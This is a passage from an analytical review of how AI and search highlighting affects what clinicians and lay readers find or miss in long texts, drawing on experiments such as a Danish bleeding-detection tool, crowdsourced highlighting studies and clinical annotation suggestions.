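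The Danish bleeding study supplies figures for a health record: s = 0.937 for the tool and, since unaided doctors overlooked 39% of mentions, u = 0.61. Assume for now that readers note every marked sentence (h = 1). An unaided reader who goes through the whole record then finds 61%. Highlighting breaks even when it also gives 61%. Setting s·h + (1 − s)·c·u equal to u and solving for s gives the break-even sensitivity:

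s = u(1 − c) / (h − c·u)

| Share of unmarked text read (c) | Relevant sentences found | Share of record read | Break-even sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.937 = 93.7% | 3% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.937 + 0.063 × 0.5 × 0.61 = 95.6% | 51% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.937 + 0.063 × 1 × 0.61 = 97.5% | 100% | 0% |

On these figures, a doctor who reads only the highlighted text finds far more than one who reads the whole record unaided, in a small fraction of the time. Reading the other 97% of the record adds less than four percentage points to what the doctor finds. Readers may make a habit of skipping it because doing so looks sensible.

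Whether reading only the marked text finds more mentions depends on the reader. A very careful doctor who would notice 95% of mentions unaided does slightly worse with the marks alone, because the tool's sensitivity is 93.7% and it would need 95% to break even. Readers may also overlook or dismiss marks. If they note only 80% of the correct ones, reading the marks alone finds 75% of mentions, and the break-even sensitivity for the original reader rises from 61% to 76%. But few doctors have time to read a whole record. One who would get through half of it unaided finds only 30.5% of mentions, which a less sensitive tool could match.

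The formula also assumes that the sentences a tool misses are as easy to notice as any others. They could be easier, like "two black, tarry stools", which the crude tool missed in the invented note but a doctor would recognise at once on reading it. They could also be harder, if they contain an odd abbreviation that neither the model nor the reader can interpret. The formula also counts every sentence equally, although missing the only mention of a brain haemorrhage matters more than missing the tenth mention of a nosebleed.

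The same calculation gives much worse results when readers use a highlight for the wrong purpose. The readmission heat-map in the invented note marked neither of the two sentences about bleeding, so its sensitivity is zero for a doctor looking for bleeding, and the chance of finding either sentence is just c·u. A source highlight has a similar gap by design, because it marks text that supports a claim. If a later note records that apixaban was restarted, the mark under "Apixaban on hold" will not point to that note. A doctor who reads half of the remaining text and notices 61% of what matters in it has about a 30% chance of finding the contradiction.

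### Misses that every reader shares

Several people usually read a hospital patient's record, and one may catch what another overlooks. If three unaided doctors each miss 39% of the relevant sentences, and their misses are independent, all three miss 0.39 × 0.39 × 0.39 = 5.9% of those sentences. If they read only the highlighted text, all three miss the same 6.3%. A fourth unaided reader would reduce the share that everyone misses to 2.3%, while a fourth reader of only the highlighted text would catch nothing more.

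Independence means that one doctor missing a sentence doesn't make another more likely to miss it. That is doubtful, since some sentences are hard for everyone. Suppose each doctor misses 10% of the easy sentences and 68% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. The average is still 39%, but three doctors now jointly miss (0.10³ + 0.68³) ÷ 2 = 15.8%. In the extreme case, where they all miss the same sentences, the joint figure stays at 39%. The 5.9% is therefore the most favourable estimate for the unaided team, and a real team might well do worse than three people who read only the marks.

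Even so, a model that scores each sentence separately will keep missing a sentence it has missed once, even if staff paste it into ten notes, whereas a person who overlooks it one day may see it the next. The remedy is for someone to keep reading the unmarked text. Three doctors who use the marks and also read everything else would jointly miss only 0.063 × 0.059 = 0.4% of relevant sentences, again assuming independence. The extra reading gives up the time saving, at least for whoever does it.

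### Rare topics and false marks

At the rates in the Danish evaluation, only about 34% of marked sentences concern bleeding, because only 1% of all sentences do. With the same sensitivity and specificity (the share of irrelevant sentences correctly left unmarked), this 34% precision would rise to 98% if half the sentences were relevant and fall below 5% if only one in a thousand were. A developer who tests a model on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant sentences can therefore report high precision for a tool that marks mostly irrelevant text in practice. The result for bleeding is still manageable, because the tool would mark only 21 of the about 750 sentences in an average admission in the evaluation, seven of them correctly.

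Rarity also affects the unmarked text. About one sentence in 97 concerns bleeding before marking, but only about one in 1,500 unmarked sentences does. People miss rare targets disproportionately often in visual search, according to *The message matters*, a study of computer marks on mammograms. So u may fall below 0.61 even for a doctor who reads the unmarked text conscientiously. This matters little with a sensitive tool, because a doctor who read everything would still find 95.6% of relevant sentences if u dropped to 0.3. With a tool that marks only 60% of relevant sentences, the same drop would cut the share found from 84% to 72%.

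False marks waste time and can change how people treat correct marks. Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is looking elsewhere while it is silent. In the formula, low compliance lowers h and high reliance lowers c. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed events to reduce only reliance.

Experiments do not support such a clean split. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly simulated drones and watch for system failures. When workload was high, pilots whose alarm was prone to false alerts caught 42% of failures, while pilots with no alarm caught 92%. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave some of their 32 students an alarm that caught every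 failure but also sounded in 32 of 40 trials without a failure. Even when the alarm was silent, these students did worse on their other task than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge themselves.

Highlights with low precision could lead doctors to ignore correct marks but also to read more of the unmarked text. Ignoring correct marks would make them miss content, and the extra reading would recover some of it but take more time. Both effects may be weaker than with alarms that interrupt a flight, because a false highlight takes only a moment to dismiss.

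### What experiments can check

If this account is right, search highlights will help readers find more relevant sentences overall but a smaller share of those the tool missed. Reporting only the total would hide this loss, so researchers need to score unmarked sentences separately and compare the results with how often unaided readers find the same sentences. The gap between aided and unaided readers should widen as the tool becomes more reliable, which experiments could test by varying the quality of the highlights.

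When highlighting saves more time, readers should also miss more unmarked content, because most of the time saved has to come from skipping unmarked text. A large saving with no increase in missed content would count against the theory, unless readers without highlights were already skipping that text. Highlighting should help hurried or inattentive readers most, while careful readers with plenty of time should gain little or even do worse.

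Two doctors using the same highlighting tool should miss more of the same sentences than two unaided doctors who miss the same number overall. An experiment can test this by giving several doctors the same record and comparing which sentences they miss, as well as how many.

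## Experiments with lay readers of highlighted text

Most studies of highlighting techniques have tested visual search, according to *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025). Spotting a red digit, for example, takes about half a second and no understanding, while reading takes longer and requires understanding. In a smaller set of experiments, students, researchers and paid online workers read whole passages with no model's answer beside them. Many of the marks worked like search highlights, pointing readers who had a question to text that might answer it.

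### Sorting documents with good and bad marks

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest of these experiments. Workers on a website that pays a few cents for each small task read a document and answered one question about it. Some decided whether the study in a research abstract involved people aged 60 or over, or whether it involved technology for online social interaction. Others decided whether an Amazon review was about a book.

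To obtain highlights of known quality, the team first had other workers mark the passages that justified their answers. Two researchers then graded each passage as good, suboptimal (somewhat helpful, but less so than other text), neutral (no help) or bad (likely to lead readers to a wrong answer). They counted good and suboptimal passages as useful.

In the first experiment, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgements. One group read plain text. Four groups saw highlights that were useful on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents. A sixth group saw several people's highlights merged, with stronger colour where more of them agreed. The instructions said only that the highlights might help.

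When every document had useful highlights, workers decided faster on two of the three questions. For book reviews, the median decision time fell from 15.6 seconds to 9.5. But the highlights did not make workers significantly more accurate on any question. Median accuracy was 94% for book reviews and 67% for social technology, with or without highlights, and the rise from 67% to 78% on the age question could have been due to chance.

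The biggest time savings came from a second experiment, in which 255 workers judged long abstracts on the social-technology question. The team increased the workload by putting six abstracts on each page instead of three, or by doubling the number of pages. Highlights were useful on 83% of the documents. They cut the median decision time from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds (44%) with six abstracts per page and from 31.5 to 20.7 seconds (34%) with twice as many pages. Accuracy stayed at 67% throughout.

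The 34% figure is safer than the 44%. With six abstracts to a page, 23% of the workers assigned plain text went ahead with the task, compared with 41% of those assigned highlights. Ramírez and colleagues warn that the plain-text group may therefore have contained more committed workers, which would bias the comparison of accuracy. If committed workers also read more slowly, the 44% overstates the time saved.

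With highlighting, workers saved a third of the time without losing accuracy, but they may still have missed more unmarked text, as predicted for faster readers. They answered one yes-or-no question about each abstract, which a single relevant sentence can be enough to answer correctly, and nobody counted the sentences they overlooked. Workers also found the question hard, and highlighting can show struggling readers where to look but can't explain what a passage means. In the first experiment, the typical worker was right about 67% of the social-technology abstracts, not far above the 56% that answering "no" every time would have achieved.

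Poor highlights lowered accuracy, though not on every question. For book reviews, the group with 33% useful highlights did significantly worse than every other group, including the one that read plain text. For social technology, only the groups with 0% and 100% useful highlights differed significantly. For the age question, no groups differed significantly.

Splitting the results by the kind of mark on each document shows the harm more clearly. The table gives F1 scores for the social-technology question, on which readers of plain text scored 0.717.

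| Documents with useful marks | Bad mark | Neutral mark | Suboptimal mark | Good mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.700 | – | – |
| 33% | 0.178 | 0.685 | 0.589 | 0.731 |
| 66% | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.556 | 0.725 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.710 | 0.744 |

Good highlights raised scores by at most 0.03 over plain text, while misleading ones could lower them by more than 0.5. Highlighting irrelevant text did little harm. The comparison is rough because the plain-text score covers all the documents, and those with misleading passages may have been harder to judge even without highlighting. Even so, a developer would gain more from removing misleading highlights than from improving good ones.

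Bad marks did the least damage in the 66% group, which had the most reliable tool, so the scores do not support the idea that a more reliable tool makes its own errors more harmful. Moher and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their letters and circles, but their unreliable tool mostly failed to mark the target, whereas a bad mark here pointed to text that suggested a wrong answer.

### Why useless marks cost less time than mixed ones

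Surprisingly, the group that saw no useful highlights answered the social-technology question fastest, taking a median of 18.5 seconds compared with 32.5 seconds for plain text. It was also faster than the group with 33% useful highlights, and that difference was statistically significant.

Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers learned to dismiss the marks and look elsewhere. A mark that is always wrong still gives readers information, because it rules a passage out. In the counting argument behind the highlighting paradox, a reader searching five places without marks needs 3 checks on average. Skipping an always-wrong mark reduces the average to 2.5, while starting with a mark that is right a third of the time reduces it only to 2.67.

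But that cannot be the whole explanation. In a text with 20 places to check, ruling one out lowers the average number of checks only from 10.5 to 10, far too little to account for the 14 seconds saved. Some workers may have stopped reading carefully. The group's accuracy was significantly lower than that of the group with 100% useful highlights, which is consistent with this explanation, although the experiment did not test it.

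A hospital tool is likely to be right too often for doctors to ignore, yet still make enough errors that they should not trust it completely. Those errors follow no rule that a doctor could easily learn. A highlight meant to explain a model's prediction might mislead doctors less over time, even when they use it for the wrong purpose. For example, if a readmission heat-map never marks bleeding, doctors looking for bleeding may learn to disregard it.

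In a third experiment, Ramírez and colleagues tested highlights from three algorithms published in 2018 and 2019. The highlights were useful on only 18% to 62% of the documents and did not significantly improve accuracy. The algorithms are obsolete, but one had a fault that developers should still look for. It searched each abstract for text that answered the question and highlighted something even when there was no answer. A tool with that fault, searching for a bleed, would highlight text in the notes of a patient who never had one.

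### Textbooks that someone else has highlighted

Used textbooks often contain the previous owner's highlighting, which may be poor. Ramírez and colleagues cite experiments published in 2009 by Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez, in which inappropriate highlighting harmed both students' reading comprehension and their ability to judge how well they had understood. The second effect is more worrying for a clinical tool, because readers who do not notice the harm have no reason to reread. Active reading seems to help, since college students who traced the text with a finger or their own highlighter did not lose comprehension, although they still judged their understanding poorly.

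In *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, Dodson, Freund and Kopak (2017) divided readers into those who tend to organise information for themselves and those who rely on outside cues. Irrelevant highlights significantly reduced comprehension only in the first group. The researchers had expected the opposite, so the result needs repeating, but it does not suggest that self-reliant doctors can ignore poor highlighting.

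Well-chosen highlights do help students learn. The meta-analysis *Effects of Learner-Generated Highlighting and Instructor-Provided Highlighting on Learning from Text* (2022) found that students given instructor-highlighted text scored higher than those given unmarked text, by an average of 0.41 standard deviations for college students and 0.48 for school students. This is a better result than the crowd workers achieved, probably because the tasks differ. The students had to remember important material, which the instructor had marked, whereas nobody knows beforehand which line in a health record will matter.

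*Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2007 eye-tracking experiment in which about half of all fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell on highlighted areas, whether or not the text there was important. It also describes a 2017 experiment in which readers directed attention to important words even when these were unmarked, and highlighting did not significantly affect what they remembered. Both highlighting and readers' own sense of what matters therefore affect where they look.

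For their own experiment, Huth and colleagues had 12 people read texts of about 100 words on animals and then answer a question from memory. Each person read five plain texts, five with highlights and five with small icons. The highlights and icons marked about half the facts in a text. Reading took 50 to 55 seconds on average in every condition. Accuracy was lowest with highlights, at 40%, and highest with icons, at about 50%, while confidence was highest with highlights. None of these differences was significant, but participants felt significantly more rushed when reading highlighted text.

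A study of twelve people is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and a 100-word text leaves readers little to skip. The feeling of being rushed still deserves attention in hospitals, where readers are already short of time. *Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading* (2026), a later eye-tracking experiment, also found no significant effect of visual additions on comprehension. In passages with few figures, readers rated plain text as less distracting and easier to understand.

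### Tools for skimming

Software that helps people skim is a closer parallel to chart review. *HiText* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that highlights the five most central sentences in an article. When the reader moves the mouse over a paragraph, the tool also shades other sentences in that paragraph by importance.

Yang and colleagues tested it with passages from practice papers for an English exam, each followed by one question about the overall message. Ten readers who answered correctly took an average of 263 seconds with plain text, 199 with five highlighted sentences and 110 with the added shading. Another ten readers had two minutes to read each passage and answer. Four answered correctly with plain text, seven with five highlighted sentences and all ten with the added shading.

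These results are the most dramatic in the lay literature, but also among the least secure. Each version of the tool was paired with a different passage, so an easier question could have produced the same pattern. The timing results also exclude three people who answered wrongly, which hides any errors made by readers who went too fast. A question about the overall message favours a tool that marks central sentences, but a doctor often needs a detail that is not central to any note, such as an old reaction to a drug. Still, the two-minute test fits the prediction that highlights help hurried readers most.

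Fok, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2023) offer better evidence because they also tested questions whose answers lay outside the highlights. Their tool, Scim, marks sentences in scientific papers in four colours, for objectives, novelty, methods and results. Nineteen people, mostly graduate students, skimmed papers with Scim and with an ordinary document reader and answered multiple-choice questions. When the answer was in highlighted text, they took an average of 94 seconds with Scim and 127 without it. When it was in unmarked text, they took 95 seconds with Scim and 108 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both kinds of question, 80% of first answers were correct with Scim and 76% without.

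Highlights that pointed away from the answer did not measurably slow participants down. This result does not show whether such highlights would make readers miss content. Participants knew that every question had an answer and kept trying until they chose the right one, so they could not stop too early. Some used the keyword search, although the researchers had worded the questions so that it would not help.

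Scim also spreads its highlights so that most paragraphs contain at least one, because people who tried an early version felt uncomfortable with long unmarked stretches. This suits scientific papers, where most paragraphs contain something worth noting. In a health record, where one sentence in a hundred may concern bleeding, spreading highlights evenly would make most of them false. A search tool has to leave long stretches unmarked, even though this makes users uncomfortable. The discomfort may be useful if it makes them check the unmarked text.

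Fok and colleagues then had 12 students use Scim for about two weeks and keep a diary. In 74 of 105 answers, the students said the highlights had helped. One student who was not very interested in a paper read the highlights as a summary instead of looking closely at the text. Several complained that highlighted sentences made little sense without the surrounding text, so they had to go back and forth through the paper. The same problem can arise in clinical notes, where "Hold apixaban today" means something different after a bleed than before a planned operation.

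Newer tools use language models to choose what stands out. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) describes one that fades less important words to grey, so that the words left dark still read grammatically. Many users described reading in two steps, first getting an overview that gave them a framework for the rest. Several measures suggested that reading was more efficient. Fok and colleagues had tried fading in an early version of Scim but dropped it because it distracted readers and made the faded text harder to read. That is a serious drawback in a health record, because a missed finding would be in the faded text.

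Highlights can also change what readers think they are looking for. In *TractorBeam* (2026), participants defined their own categories, a model marked matching passages, and participants thought aloud as they reviewed the marks. They rarely kept their original categories. One participant reasoned at length about why the model had put a passage in a different category, then decided that the model's choice made sense. That participant may have learned from a good suggestion or given in to a poor one, and the task had no right answers against which to check.

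### How readers misjudge shades of colour

A heat-map adds another source of error, because readers have to judge how much each shade means. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from customer reviews, with the words in shades of red. The workers believed the colour showed how much each word had influenced a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. For each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the model. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so any pattern in the ratings that the shades didn't explain had to come from the words or the readers.

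Shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, as it should. But readers also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, after which ratings fell. The initial rise may be because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Readers also gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to strongly positive or negative words. Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

The effect of positive and negative words suggests that people partly rated which words mattered to them instead of answering the question they were asked. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would be important. Yet Edin and colleagues found that coding models put heavy attention on punctuation, so a reader who discounts a highlighted full stop may be ignoring a faithful sign that the model is working in an odd way.

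Word length again had an effect among 25 German speakers rating words for a fact-checking model, and among 60 people who saw real scores from integrated gradients. Capital letters also raised the German speakers' ratings. A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that the words next to a coloured word also change how important it seems.

Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections. The first used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words lighter or darker. This stopped ratings from rising over the session, but it replaced the word-length bias with a different one that was just as strong. The second showed each score as a bar with a fixed scale, separate from the text. The bars removed the word-length bias, but ratings still rose over the session. Neither method fixed most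 of the other distortions.

Clinical notes are full of short, capitalised abbreviations. "PE" (pulmonary embolism) might look less important than it should because it has two letters, or more important because it is in capitals. Only a test with clinicians could show which effect is stronger. Bars might be practical for a single note, but hardly for a chart of 58,000 words. Marking everything above a cut-off in one colour spares readers from comparing shades, but it hides real differences between the scores.

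### Which findings carry over to clinicians

Clinicians understand the text better than most of these readers did. Many of the crowd workers struggled with the question, whereas a doctor can see at a glance that a marked sentence about a bleeding risk does not describe a bleed. Misleading marks should therefore do less harm when a doctor reads the marked text carefully. But medical knowledge does not help with an unmarked sentence that the doctor never reads. Such knowledge could even worsen the kind of error that Schuff and colleagues found, since experts have firmer opinions about which words ought to influence a model.

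Records are also far longer than the texts these readers were given, so highlighting could save more time but also leave more unread text in which a finding could be missed. A crowd worker risked a few cents on a wrong answer, and Scim's users could try again, but a doctor's miss could injure a patient. Doctors who know this may check more of the unmarked text, which would protect the patient but reduce the time saved. A hospital therefore cannot assume it would get the 34% or 44% saving that Ramírez and colleagues measured.

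The finding that readers adapt to highlighting is the least likely to transfer to clinicians. Crowd workers saw up to 18 documents in a row with the same quality of highlighting, and they made fewer mistakes with highlights as they completed more pages. A doctor sees different patients and topics, and may never learn that the tool left out an important line. Results from search tasks also don't apply directly to source highlights, because marks beside a model's answer can make readers more willing to believe it, as they did in *HoT* (2025).

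Lawyers may be a better guide to how experts would use such tools, because they too read long documents in which missing a detail can have serious consequences. In interviews for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), legal experts tried the tool that fades less important words. One said it was "basically sparing me from doing the first reading". Another would use it only to refresh their memory of a document they had already read in full. A ward doctor returning to a familiar patient could do the same, but an emergency physician meeting a patient for the first time has not read the record before. Highlights would help that physician most, but the physician would also be the least likely to notice what they leave out.

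## Experiments with clinicians searching records

The most direct evidence on search highlights comes from experiments in which doctors, medical students and research staff looked for information in clinical text with and without highlights. They usually found more with highlights. But most of these experiments are small, and few researchers checked how readers dealt with the text that the software didn't highlight.

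### Where unaided doctors overlook bleeding

Laursen and colleagues, who built the Danish bleeding tool, first measured what doctors miss without help. An experienced doctor wrote a fictional record of 79 notes containing 21 sentences about bleeding, and six doctors had ten minutes to find those sentences in their hospital's record system. The team tracked the doctors' eyes and counted a sentence as found if a doctor's gaze stayed on it for at least a second. The 39% miss rate given earlier comes from this test.

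Position and layout strongly affected which mentions of bleeding the doctors found. They found all seven at the beginning of a note, but on average only 6.8 of the 14 in the middle. They found 8.5 of the 10 mentions in bullet points and 5.3 of the 11 in paragraphs. Highlighting could therefore help most when a bleed is described in a paragraph in the middle of a note.

These breakdowns do not quite match the headline figure. Each adds up to 13.8 mentions found out of 21, which would mean the doctors missed 34%. The difference is one mention per doctor and hardly affects the theory, since u in the formula would be 0.66 instead of 0.61. The one-second rule is a bigger source of uncertainty, because a doctor can take in the word "nosebleed" in less than a second, or look at a line for longer without registering what it means. Laursen and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with other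 thresholds.

### The same record, read twice

Thirteen doctors then tried the tool on records of real hospital stays. Seven read record A, which had 63 sentences about bleeding, and six read record B, which had 51. Each doctor first read the record unaided, in a Word document laid out like the hospital's system, and marked every sentence about bleeding in red. The doctors then practised with the tool on a different record. Finally, they reread the first record with the tool's yellow highlights. Each reading could last up to ten minutes.

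| | A, unaided | A, highlighted | B, unaided | B, highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions found in the whole record | 45% | 93% | 26% | 75% |
| Mentions missed in the text the doctor reviewed | 33% | 0% | 46% | 11% |

Every doctor found more mentions the second time. The two rows of the table suggest that this was at least partly because the text they reviewed contained more of the mentions. In record A, unaided doctors found 45% of all the mentions and 67% of those in the text they reviewed, so that text must have contained about 67% of all the mentions (0.45 ÷ 0.67). With highlights, the text they reviewed contained 93%. In record B, the share rose from 48% to 84%.

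The doctors got further through the record and missed fewer mentions along the way, and the two changes mattered about equally. With only the first change, they would have found about 62% of the mentions in record A and 46% in record B, compared with 67% and 43% with only the second.

### How much of the gain came from the highlights

All thirteen doctors read the record without highlights first, and none read it twice without them, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the highlights from the effect of reading the record a second time. Laursen and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have remembered where some mentions were, although they expected the long records, the practice record in between and the time limit to make this less of a problem.

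A rough calculation suggests that a second look cannot explain the whole gain. Suppose a doctor remembered every mention from the first reading and spent the second ten minutes reading on at the same pace and with the same care. In record B, the doctor would find 52% of the mentions, double the first total. In record A, the doctor would reach the end, have time to recheck about half of the earlier text, and find about 75%. With highlights, the doctors found 75% in record B and 93% in record A. But doctors who had learned the layout of a record could have gone faster than this calculation assumes, so the highlights may explain only part of the remaining gap.

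The study does not show that highlighting saves time. The doctors had at most ten minutes, and the published results include how many mentions they found and how they rated the tool, but not how long they took. Laursen and colleagues nevertheless list "a less time-consuming chart review" among the implications. With highlighting, the doctors covered more of the record within the same limit, which suggests they read faster. But doctors who read faster may still use all ten minutes to cover more text.

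The researchers also scored doctors on the same task they had built the tool to do. With the yellow marks on the screen, a doctor could score well just by turning each yellow sentence red. Since the researchers reported only the share of true mentions found, accepting a false mark did not lower a doctor's score. The marks also showed the doctors what counted as a mention. One participant learned from the tool, or was reminded, that "grade 1" referred to a scale for blood in the urine. That kind of prompt would be useful on a ward, but it means some of the improvement came from learning the test's definition of bleeding.

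Both records were also unusual, since the median admission among the 566 in the team's evaluation had three sentences about bleeding. Missing one sentence can change the answer in a record with only three, while missing some of the 63 in record A may not matter because many are probably repeats.

The published results do not separate the sentences that the tool marked from those it missed, so they cannot show whether highlighting made doctors overlook more unmarked content. There is a hint of this in Record B, whose readers still missed 11% of the mentions in the text they reviewed, even though they noticed that the tool had not found everything. Their miss rates also varied much less than before, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points instead of 24. This would be expected if they all missed the same unmarked sentences, but similar miss rates do not prove that they did.

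In the larger evaluation, the model missed 8.9% of sentences about major bleeding and 5.0% of those about minor bleeding. The team considers the difference small, but it means that a doctor who reads only the highlights would miss a larger share of the sentences about the more serious bleeding.

In interviews, 11 of the 13 doctors preferred working with the tool. Readers of record A rated its usefulness at 4.0 out of 5, and readers of record B at 3.7. The doctors thought it could help in an emergency department, where they need a patient's history from specialties they do not know well and may not know which terms to search for. They did not ask how the model worked, because they could judge a highlighted sentence by reading it. Several expected to read faster by looking only at the highlights if they came to trust the tool, but participants also worried about trusting it blindly. They did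 not say exactly how accurate it would have to be.

### Highlighting what has changed

A doctor may want to know what is new since the last visit rather than look for one topic. Farri, Rahman and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of a Prototype Visualization Tool for New Information*, tested software that coloured new details in clinic notes, using separate colours for categories such as complaints, test results and treatment plans. Eight interns, doctors at the start of their training, each worked through two of four cases, one with the colours and one without. Each case included eight or nine real notes from one year of a patient's care. The interns talked aloud as they read and then wrote a note of their own.

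The results section reports that the interns took 36 minutes with the tool and 43 without it, and the table of individual times confirms this. The abstract lists the two figures in an order that implies the reverse. Each figure is the sum of two interns' times, because two interns did each case under each condition. A single intern averaged 18.3 minutes with the tool and 21.6 without it.

That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Interns varied so much that, on the same case without the tool, one took 9 minutes and another 32. The tool appeared to help with summarising a record and writing a referral, where the combined time of four interns fell from 88 to 55 minutes. For two hospital admission notes, the combined time rose from 85 to 91 minutes. Farri and colleagues suggest that an admission requires wide reading, so colouring the new parts saves little time. This is plausible,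 but they noticed the pattern only after seeing the results.

The abstract also mistakenly lists fewer "accurate inferences" with the tool. According to the tables, these were incorrect inferences, such as guessing that a nasal allergy spray was for blood pressure. The interns made 5 with the tool and 9 without it. They failed to retrieve 9 pieces of existing information with the tool and 27 without it. Neither difference was significant.

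Farri and colleagues counted missing information from what the interns said aloud, such as one intern's remark about not being able to see what treatment a patient had received. The count therefore includes only information that the interns knew they had failed to find. It would leave out an old drug reaction that an intern overlooked without realising it. The danger with highlighting is that clinicians will miss information in this way. One intern raised this concern in the interviews, saying that the colours could mislead by implying that nothing else had changed.

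### Pre-filled marks and the items left over

Researchers can count unnoticed misses more easily when they have a complete answer key. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had such a key in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, a study of clinical annotation, in which people mark every medical concept in a note and link it to an entry in a very large dictionary. An annotator might link "carbo", for example, to the cancer drug carboplatin. The 18 participants, described in the paper as clinicians, were 14 medical students and four medical school graduates.

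In the first stage, the participants chose which words to mark. In the second, most of them saw notes in which software had already marked the 76% of concepts whose wording exactly matched a dictionary entry. They could accept, change or delete each suggestion, and they still had to find the remaining concepts themselves.

Participants accepted more than 99% of the fully correct suggestions. Those who worked without suggestions marked a median of 89% of the same concepts, so the software prevented some misses. However, participants with suggestions marked a median of only 58% of the concepts that the software had left unmarked, compared with 74% for those without suggestions.

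Only three people worked without suggestions in the second stage, so comparing participants with their own first-stage performance is more reliable than comparing the two groups. On the kinds of concept that the software would have left unmarked, people who received suggestions did 12% worse on average than in the first stage, while those who did not receive them did 4% better. Only one person improved with suggestions. Performance fell most on terms of several words, such as "decompensated CHF" (worsening heart failure). Everyone without suggestions marked that phrase, but only half of those with suggestions did.

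The participants did not notice the change. Everyone who received suggestions believed that the pre-filled marks had made it easier to find the rest. One reported double-checking for parts that nobody had annotated, yet the share of such concepts this person found had dropped from 63% to 37%. The size of the drop was unrelated to how well people had done in the first stage, so a hospital could not avoid the drop by giving the tool only to its most accurate readers.

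Putting these medians into the formula for what a reader finds shows how a total can hide the loss:

- with suggestions: 0.76 × 0.99 + 0.24 × 0.58 = 0.89
- without suggestions: 0.76 × 0.89 + 0.24 × 0.74 = 0.85

Levy and colleagues did find slightly higher totals with suggestions.

One group saw additional suggestions on text that should not have been marked, including the word "sister", and its members kept a third of these suggestions on average. Nobody in the other groups marked "sister" or the paper's other examples.

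These effects could be larger or smaller in chart review than in annotation. The participants may have relied on pre-filled marks more than a doctor reviewing a chart would, because the marks were easy to accept with a quick click, mistakes had no consequences for a patient, and marking hundreds of concepts is tedious. But they were also told to find everything. A doctor on a ward, who isn't told to do this, has more reason to stop after the last highlight.

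### A coverage score that counts ignored flags

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a tool that compares an AI-written summary with its source. It flags source sentences that seem both important and missing from the summary, and summary sentences that the source does not support. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, did 75 reviews of doctor–patient conversations and hospital notes. The team randomly chose which documents would carry flags. In each review, the clinician highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary and then edited the summary.

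The main result was that "assisted coverage", the share of omissions that either the clinician highlighted or the software flagged, rose from 50.4% without flags to 79.0% with them. Reviews took no longer with flags (11.3 minutes compared with 11.4). Assisted coverage can be higher than the share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves. For example, if a summary leaves out ten important sentences, the software flags six, and the clinician highlights five, including three of those six, then coverage is 8 out of 10 although the clinician highlighted only five.

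Because of this rule, a clinician who highlighted nothing would still have scored 56.7% with the tool, more than the 50.4% that the same clinicians scored by reading the documents without it. Their own highlights are a fairer measure of what they found. These covered 50.4% of omissions without the tool and 60.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The fairer measure may be slightly too strict, since a clinician might see no reason to highlight a sentence that is already flagged. The team also used GPT-5 to check 70 of the edited summaries. Editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. The flags showed clinicians more of the omitted information, but there is no sign that clinicians added more of it to the summaries.

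The software failed to flag 43.3% of the omissions, and clinicians using it found unflagged omissions amounting to 22.3% of the total. The paper's figures therefore suggest that they caught about half of what the software missed (22.3 ÷ 43.3), roughly the same share as they found of all omissions without the tool. This is reassuring, although the unflagged omissions may have been easier or harder to spot than the rest. A better test would compare how often clinicians with and without flags found the same unflagged sentences.

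Three readers are too few to support a general claim. Without flags, one found 20% of the omissions, while the others found 63% and 70%. The answer key is also uncertain. GPT-5 decided which sentences were true omissions, and its list matched only 15.2% of the sentences that clinicians highlighted while using the tool and 17.7% of the tool's own flags. Bedi and colleagues call the study preliminary and list over-reliance among the things to measure next.

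### Typed searches and ranked notes

Many clinicians already use a simpler kind of highlight, the coloured matches that appear when they type a word into a search box. *Evaluating the Impact on Clinical Task Efficiency* (Park, Watson and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of answering questions from a record: scrolling without search, an exact word search, and a broader search that also found synonyms, abbreviations and misspellings. Typing "heart" into the broader search also highlighted "coronary" and "HF", for heart failure.

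Nineteen doctors and 16 medical students each answered ten questions about each of three fictional patients, using a different method for each patient. Every patient had 20 documents, and there was no time limit.

| Method | Accuracy | Minutes per patient |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 83.8% | 20.2 |
| Exact word search | 83.7% | 17.0 |
| Smarter search | 88.1% | 17.9 |

Unlike the Danish study, this one timed the whole task, and both kinds of search saved two to three minutes. The gain in accuracy is less certain. Park and colleagues treated p-values below 0.10 as significant, instead of the usual 0.05, and the comparison between the smarter search and no search only just met that looser standard (p = 0.08). The smarter search did clearly better than the exact word search, but the exact search was unusually limited because it matched only whole words, so typing "anticoag" would not have found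 "anticoagulant".

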